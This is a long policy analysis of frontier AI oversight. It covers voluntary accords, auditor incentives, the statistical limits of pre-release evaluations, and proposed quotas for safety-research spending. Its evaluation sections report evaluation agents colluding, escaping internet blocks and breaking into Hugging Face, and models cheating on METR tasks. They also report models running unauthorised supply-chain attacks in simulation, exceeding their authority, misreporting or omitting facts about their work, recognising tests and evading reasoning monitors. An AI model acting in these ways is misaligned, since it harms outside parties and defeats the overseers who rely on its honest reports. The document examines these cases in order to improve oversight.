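The third layer is close to a compliance audit, since the outsider checks whether the company's own controls work. The quoted terms do not require the outsider to judge whether those controls are strong enough. The results go to the board, with no duty to tell the government or the public. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text says lawmakers might later codify the steps.

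On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC that officials would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. According to MeriTalk, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance. That would fix a serious weakness, but the task force was still working on its recommendations.

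Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. This order is odd because an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit.

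Earlier pledges give some reason for caution. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on security testing and information sharing from leading AI companies. After the 2024 election FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said they would (*FedScoop's Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). The commitments had some effect, since Google and Salesforce published progress reports, but it was unclear which improvements the companies would have made anyway.

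Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, a more demanding arrangement than the Accord. These are outside testers who work inside a company with continuing access to its models. They could watch a training run, see a model before its release and ask an engineer about an odd result the same day. A yearly auditor would have to reconstruct this from records. The SAFE AI Act would give government staff a similar role.

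Both promises are still voluntary. Their value depends on terms that a company can set itself, such as which models the evaluators may see, whether they may publish a finding it dislikes, and whether it can dismiss them. Evaluators who share an office with the people they are checking may also come to see problems as their colleagues do. Regular rotation and a duty to report to someone outside the company would reduce that risk. To show that it had kept its promise, a company would need to publish the evaluators' terms as well as announce their arrival.

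The main schemes for outside review compare as follows.

| Scheme | What the outsider checks | How often | Maximum fine | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Compliance and adequacy | Every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed; replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance | Yearly | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed |
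| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Compliance and adequacy | Yearly for compliance; at least every six months for adequacy | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted |
| White House Accord | Whether internal controls work | Not fixed | None | Voluntary |

### When the company pays its auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay the organisation that audits it. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Companies have paid their financial auditors for more than a century, with mixed results.

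The best-known failure is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Together, these fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. An IVO could depend even more on each client, because probably only a handful of developers would qualify as very large. If an IVO had three clients that paid equal fees, it would lose a third of its income if one left.

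Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required lead partners to leave an account after five years. Independent directors, instead of managers, now choose the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the failures came from a wish to please the client.

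In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that isolates the incentive better. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show which change mattered most.

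The FRONTIER Act contains some of these remedies. For the yearly compliance audit, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. An IVO must prove its independence from the AI industry to obtain a licence, and can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough. The under secretary can order a repeat assessment, similar to the rechecks in Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were really independent.

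The bill lacks random assignment and a central fund. Congress could add both by charging developers a fee and letting the under secretary assign IVOs at random. The bill already charges large developers for registration, so a second fee would not be a radical change. The strongest objection is that a randomly chosen IVO may know little about a particular company's systems. Assignments of two or three years would give it time to learn them without making it depend on the company for renewal.

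Investors who relied on false accounts can sometimes sue the auditor, but the bill would make an IVO immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would probably accept the work without some protection, since one claim could bankrupt them, but the bill could protect honest mistakes without protecting gross negligence. The main pressure left on an IVO would be the risk of losing its licence, and a regulator with only two or three licensed IVOs might hesitate to revoke one.

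## What pre-release tests can and cannot show

Auditors and approval authorities would both depend on tests of the model itself, which are of little use if a dangerous model can pass them. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) pointed out that governments were already requiring tests for dangerous abilities, although nobody knew how to test for them comprehensively and reliably. Evaluators have built harder tests since then. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

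### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. It has four steps:

1. Evaluators choose a threat, such as a novice using the model to make a virus, and work out which abilities it requires.
2. They build tasks that need those abilities but are safe to run, and find out how well people do on them.
3. They draw out the model's best performance. They give it tools, try different instructions, allow it to reason at length and often remove its safeguards, because an attacker might get around them.
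4. They compare the result with a threshold, above which the developer must add protections or hold the model back.

METR examined whether OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might automate AI research, or copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. It estimated that the model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR had already judged that small improvements on an earlier model, GPT-5, were unlikely to create either danger. The new result was in line with the trend, and METR saw no risky change in how OpenAI had built the model, so it called the model a low-risk step.

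Other evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, for example whether it stays within its instructions. A model can be capable of an attack and never attempt one, so a regulator needs to test both capability and behavior.

### Why a clean record proves little

If a model completes a dangerous task once, evaluators know that it can. A failure can have many causes. The instructions may have been clumsy, the model may have lacked a tool, refused to try or underperformed on purpose, or the task may be impossible. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, has 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had not been solved by any of the company's models before the incident, and some of those may have no known solution.

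Testers also make far fewer attempts than attackers can. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. Someone who can try 100 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, evaluators look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

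(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. A model used a million times a day could then misbehave 10,000 times a day. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need 300,000 clean runs. At an assumed $50 a run, these would cost $15 million, more than CAISI's annual budget.

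UK AISI tested three OpenAI models in simulated environments and recorded how often each carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates as 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is strong evidence of a problem. The zero is harder to interpret, because UK AISI would have needed at least 47 runs without an attack to rule out a rate as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's with 95% confidence.

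The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which they seldom are, so it can make a clean record look better than it is. Evaluators learn less from running ten tasks 30 times each than from running 300 different tasks, because the model may pass every repeat for the same reason. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately shared their findings, so misbehaviour in one run led to misbehaviour in many others.

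### Three answers for one model

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1 and the horizon is 11.3 hours, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 2.8 hours, but only half of those that take 11.3 hours. A long horizon therefore does not mean people can rely on the model for work of that length.

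In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon changed enormously depending on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
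|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates the largest figure to nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. If a law barred the release of models with a horizon above 40 hours, whether this model passed would depend on the scoring rule. METR's usual rule is reasonable for measuring how much legitimate work a model can do, but it is less suitable for measuring danger, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test takes skills that could do damage elsewhere.

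METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

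Even when models don't cheat, too few tasks are long enough to test the newest ones. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that evaluators have often guessed how long the very long tasks would take a person. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails the hardest tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

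A regulator also could not assume that each tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon represents the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

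METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Such tasks are closer to real research than coding problems with a known answer, but people have to judge the results, which makes testing slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

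### How tests differ from use

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can score every task. The model never has to deal with other AI agents, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

These differences can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded without help at 46% of its own research tasks lasting two to four hours, and at 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. A model with an 11-hour horizon should do better. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is probably right about research as a whole, although success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to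 25% for writing some kinds of code. His argument is less reassuring about safety, because the same test conditions can also hide dangers. A test of single agents does not show what hundreds might do together.

#### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI later reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

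If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs it doesn't recognise provide evidence about its behaviour in use. Suppose it completes 300 runs without misbehaving. If it recognised none of them as tests, the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If it recognised 20.6%, 238 useful runs remain and the limit rises to about 1.3%. If it recognised 90%, only 30 remain and the limit rises to about 10%. If it recognised all of them, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

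Evaluators probably underestimate models' awareness of being tested, since they usually look for it in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi says that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without always writing so, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. He concludes that later Astra models will always recognise evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. This extrapolates from two models, but a regulator that relied on written reasoning would have to take it seriously.

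Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's recognition of the simulation might have affected its behaviour, and the model sometimes justified an attack by reasoning that the attack was harmless. Its attack rate of 29.2% could therefore be higher than in real use. UK AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, because the model sometimes went ahead after concluding that an action was outside the permitted scope.

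In its June evaluation, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot rule that out with ordinary pre-release tests. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which is one of the best arguments for embedding evaluators.

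More realistic tests may help because a model should find them harder to distinguish from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, includes a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulation based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. The forecast will still miss uses that nobody at OpenAI has tried.

### When a test causes the harm

The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was meant to determine which safeguards OpenAI's models needed, so the company ran them without some of the protections its customers get. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the break-in.

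The warnings began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training started leaving messages for one another and got around a block on internet access. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's security team fixed some of the weaknesses in early July and let testing resume. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

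The attack did not raise most of the agents' scores, because they had already found the correct answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. Evaluators include such tasks to find the limit of a model's ability, but here the agents kept trying increasingly risky ways to solve them.

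OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the review left out the missed warnings of May and June. A public investigator free to choose the dates would probably have started with those warnings.

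Anthropic had similar failures. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

Testers who leave a model's safeguards on may underestimate what an attacker could do with it, but removing them makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Evaluators can partly ease this conflict by monitoring a model closely, which doesn't make it less capable. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitors after studying the incident.

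OpenAI now requires monitoring of every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around another internet block. By then, detection had improved far more than response. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

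A law that requires dangerous tests should therefore also regulate how testers run them. It could require isolation from the internet, continuous monitoring and a named person with the power to stop a test. It could also let models abandon impossible tasks without penalty. Government laboratories and private auditors would need to meet the same standard, because the American AI Security Act and the MONITOR Act would have them test the same models. Incident-reporting rules would also need to cover structured tests, which the rules in the AI Kill Switch Act do not.

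### What testers found in GPT-6.1 Astra

Imperfect tests can still find serious problems. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model acted beyond its authority without checking with the user, and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

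The tests could support this decision because they compared two models. If the old model exceeds its authority in 5% of 400 runs and the new one in 10%, the gap of five percentage points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A few hundred runs can therefore be enough to show that a new model is worse than the old one, even though 300,000 might not be enough to show that it is safe. A regulator could block any model that does clearly worse than the last one, without treating a pass as proof of safety. But if the last model was already dangerous, the comparison would set too low a standard.

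The case also shows that a developer can choose both the tests and the standard for itself, as OpenAI did. The press reports do not identify the two evaluations. OpenAI also had to weigh safety against usefulness. The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. The new model may be much more honest than the one OpenAI shelved, but outsiders cannot check this without both sets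 of results and the standard OpenAI applied to them.

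## Requiring companies to spend a fixed share on safety research

AI developers do much of the research on better tests and safer models, but they put far more effort into making their models more capable. One proposal would require each developer to spend at least a third of its research budget on safety. Scientists have called for this since 2023, but as of December 2026 no frontier developer was legally required to do so.

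### The one-third proposal

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), and *Science* published a later version in May 2024. They addressed large technology companies and public funders, and described the proposed one-third share as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. They argued that without faster progress on safety, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who accept more risk. According to Insurance Journal (2023), they also wanted companies to be legally liable for foreseeable and preventable harms.

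Chinese and Western scientists proposed the same figure in October 2023 at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) names the conveners as Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In a joint statement, the scientists asked leading developers to commit at least a third of AI research and development to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

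A second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, repeated the figure. The third, in Venice that September, focused on other measures. The requests summarised in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) include emergency preparedness and research on verifying developers' safety claims, but no fixed share. Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements, but he did not mention any rule based on the one-third figure.

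The closest thing to a bill is the Frontier AI Safety Act, which California State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, put forward in October 2026. It would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the amount publicly and have it independently verified. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) does not give the percentage. Neither Saxena's list of duties under the FRONTIER Act in Congress nor Baker Botts' summary of those in Anthropic's draft includes a required share for safety research.

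Two research groups have suggested variations. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have the government set minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for safety research, preferably done in the open. Companies could use the rest to improve their models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers a conditional rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into safety work or wider use of existing AI. This avoids burdening companies before the danger appears, but research takes time, so a company that waits until it crosses the threshold may start too late.

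### What a quota has to define

A law would have to specify what total the share is calculated from, what counts as safety research, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that falls short.

The obvious way to measure the share is by research spending, which companies already track, but they have some freedom to classify costs as research or product development. Staff numbers are easier to check, but they leave out the chips that take up much of a frontier developer's budget. Computing power is hard to hide and closer to what limits the research. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. From outside, a training run that makes a model more honest may look just like one that makes it a better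 programmer.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, including $600 million on work that everyone would agree is safety research. A one-third quota requires $3.33 billion, so the company is $2.73 billion short. It could close the gap by relabeling other research in its existing budget as safety research.

| Existing work | Yearly cost | Reason to call it safety research |
|---|---|---|
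| Research already labelled as safety | $0.60 billion | No change |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $1.20 billion | It makes models do what users intend |
| Protecting models and data from theft | $0.60 billion | A stolen model could help criminals |
| Testing products before release | $0.50 billion | Tests find dangerous behaviour |
| Building filters and monitors for customer products | $0.45 billion | They stop some misuse |
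| **Total** | **$3.35 billion** | |

The company now reports a safety share of 33.5% without having paid for any new experiments. None of the labels is an outright lie, since the original proposal covered "safety and ethical use" and its list of research problems included defences against cyberattacks and influence campaigns. The company could also cut its quota from $3.33 billion to $2 billion by reclassifying $4 billion of training costs from research to product development.

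Companies relabelled other expenses as research under a similar rule in China, which gave tax cuts to firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu used the firms' tax records to estimate in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of reported research spending. The policy also increased real research, so relabelling weakens a quota but does not necessarily make it ineffective.

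A regulator could make it harder for companies to relabel other work as safety research by publishing a narrow list of eligible work, auditing a company's spending on it in a base year, and counting only increases after that. It could also require the company to give part of the money to outside researchers, since a grant to a university is difficult to fake. Checking the remaining spending would require access to project plans and computing logs, which evaluators inside the company would be well placed to review. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor how it allocates computing power, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

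The penalty for underspending has to exceed what a company gains by it. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, and many companies would rather pay that than take $2.73 billion away from their next model. A better penalty would make the company pay the whole shortfall into an independent research fund, so that the money would reach safety research whether or not the company complied.

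### What companies and funders spend now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is an unusually specific figure for a frontier developer to publish, but the company decided what to count, and one week may not be typical.

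Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a rough idea of the money involved. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If safety research's 6% share held for the whole half-year and for all of that spending, it used about $360 million of compute. A one-third share would be almost $2 billion, and neither amount includes salaries.

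Anthropic also plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years on a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which will add $1 billion of its own, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). The money will expand the capacity for independent assessments of AI. Anthropic's $200 million a year would count towards a quota only if the law treated assessment as research.

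Governments and foundations appear to spend much less. UK AISI and CAISI have a combined budget of roughly $90 million a year, which also covers routine testing. Separate public funds give research grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), long the largest foundation in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a call for proposals in early 2025. That figure covers only one round, so it understates total foundation spending.

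Counting publications gives a broader but cruder measure. The 2024 article in Science estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 2% for 2017 to 2022, using software to classify articles by their titles and abstracts. That figure depends on which articles the software classifies as safety research, and a short workshop paper counts as much as a project that took years. Publication counts also leave out research that companies don't publish.

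### Jones's model of how much to spend

The one-third figure is a judgement, not the result of a cost-benefit analysis. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes a more systematic approach to the related question of how much of its income a whole society should spend on reducing the risk. He starts with the value of a statistical life, a measure of what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US policymakers use a value of about $10 million.

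The most that is worth paying per person is then:

spending = r × f × V

Here r is the risk that AI kills everyone, f is the fraction of that risk the spending removes, and V is the value of a statistical life. If the risk is 1% and the spending removes all of it, the formula gives 0.01 × 1 × $10 million = $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or 5 to 6% of US income per person, assumed to be $90,000. This is close to the 5% of GDP (a country's total yearly output) that Jones says could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

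| Risk over 20 years | Fraction removed | Most worth paying per person per year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | $5,000 | 5.6% |
| 1% | Half | $2,500 | 2.8% |
| 1% | One-tenth | $500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | One-tenth | $50 | 0.06% |

The result is proportional to each of the three inputs, so halving the value of a life would halve every answer. Economists can estimate that value from the wages people demand for dangerous jobs, and their estimates seldom differ by a factor of ten. Estimates of the risk, and of how much of it research could remove, easily differ by that much, so most of the uncertainty in the result comes from these two inputs. The evidence for both is poor. DT Next reports that Jones had to rely on other people's guesses for the risk.

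The formula gives the maximum worth spending, which is usually more than the best amount to spend. Suppose the risk is 1%, the first $500 per person removes 30% of it, and the next $500 removes another 2%. The first $500 brings a benefit worth $1,500, but the second brings only $100, so society should stop after the first. In Jones's model, which allows for diminishing returns like these, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

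That last condition matters politically. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democratic government cannot base its policy on the value of all future people, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from those alive now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

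The one-third quota is small by this standard. If American AI developers spent $150 billion a year on research, a third would be $50 billion, or about 0.16% of a $31 trillion economy. Jones's model therefore makes the proposal look affordable, but it doesn't justify choosing a third, or making AI companies pay instead of taxpayers. The result also depends on the spending reducing risk. If companies only relabel existing work as safety research, they remove no additional risk, and the model justifies no spending on it.

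### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to four years of research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and another senior researcher, Jan Leike, led a new "superalignment" team to do this research.

Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024 Sam Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The original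 pledge had covered research on superintelligence, so this broader version was much easier to meet.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. OpenAI's chief financial officer later put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the 2023 figure is a fair measure of what OpenAI had secured, a fifth of it is about 2% of the 2025 capacity. Fortune found that OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20% every year or a total of 20% over the four years.

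OpenAI could still keep its promise, since the four years end in July 2027. But outsiders could not tell whether it had, because OpenAI did not promise to report its computing use publicly and named nobody to check it. The evidence that the team was short of computing power comes from a former leader and anonymous colleagues, and it concerns only one company. Even so, the case shows how easily a company can drop or redefine a voluntary quota when safety research competes with its products for chips.

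Good safety research also depends on staff being able to report bad news, and a company could meet a one-third quota while still discouraging them from doing so. In October 2026, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

A legal quota would apply to competitors equally, which would ease the collective action problem that Schiff described. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

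### When safety research makes models more capable

Some critics object that safety research can speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. For example, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed how to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, a far more useful product.

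How much a quota slows capability research depends on which activity gives up the computing power. Gan assumes that a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power. To devote one-third of its research computing power to safety without taking any from customers, the developer would cut capability research to 36.7% of the total and raise safety research to 18.3%. Capability research would then run at √(36.7 / 50), or about 86%, of its former pace.

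If safety research also advances capabilities, but only half as well as capability research does, the new pace is √(45.8 / 52.5), or about 93% of the old one. Development still slows down because the added safety research replaces capability research, which advances capabilities more. But if the developer instead takes the computing power from serving customers, it can keep capability research at 50% and raise safety research to 25%. Development then becomes about 9% faster than before. A legislator worried about this side effect should therefore limit capability research directly, as well as requiring more safety research.

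Gan mainly asks whether taking computing power for safety research from capability research or from paying customers would harm customers less. The first delays better models, while the second reduces the service customers get today. Gan cites one frontier developer whose 2026 accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, taking the computing power from capability research harms customers less. Gan also finds that little is lost by committing to a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless safety research also advances capabilities. These results come from a model with assumed risks, so they are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting what a quota would achieve.

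A quota would also affect which safety research companies do. A company that must spend a third of its budget on safety will prefer projects that improve its products, such as making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably. It has less commercial reason to study how a model might deceive its evaluators. A regulator could correct for this by giving less credit for work with an obvious commercial benefit, though that would cause many more disputes over definitions.

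### When AI systems do the safety research

A quota counted in people or money also assumes that headcount and spending are a reasonable guide to how much research gets done. AI systems that do research weaken that assumption. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable.

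The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with ideas from experienced human researchers did not improve the results.

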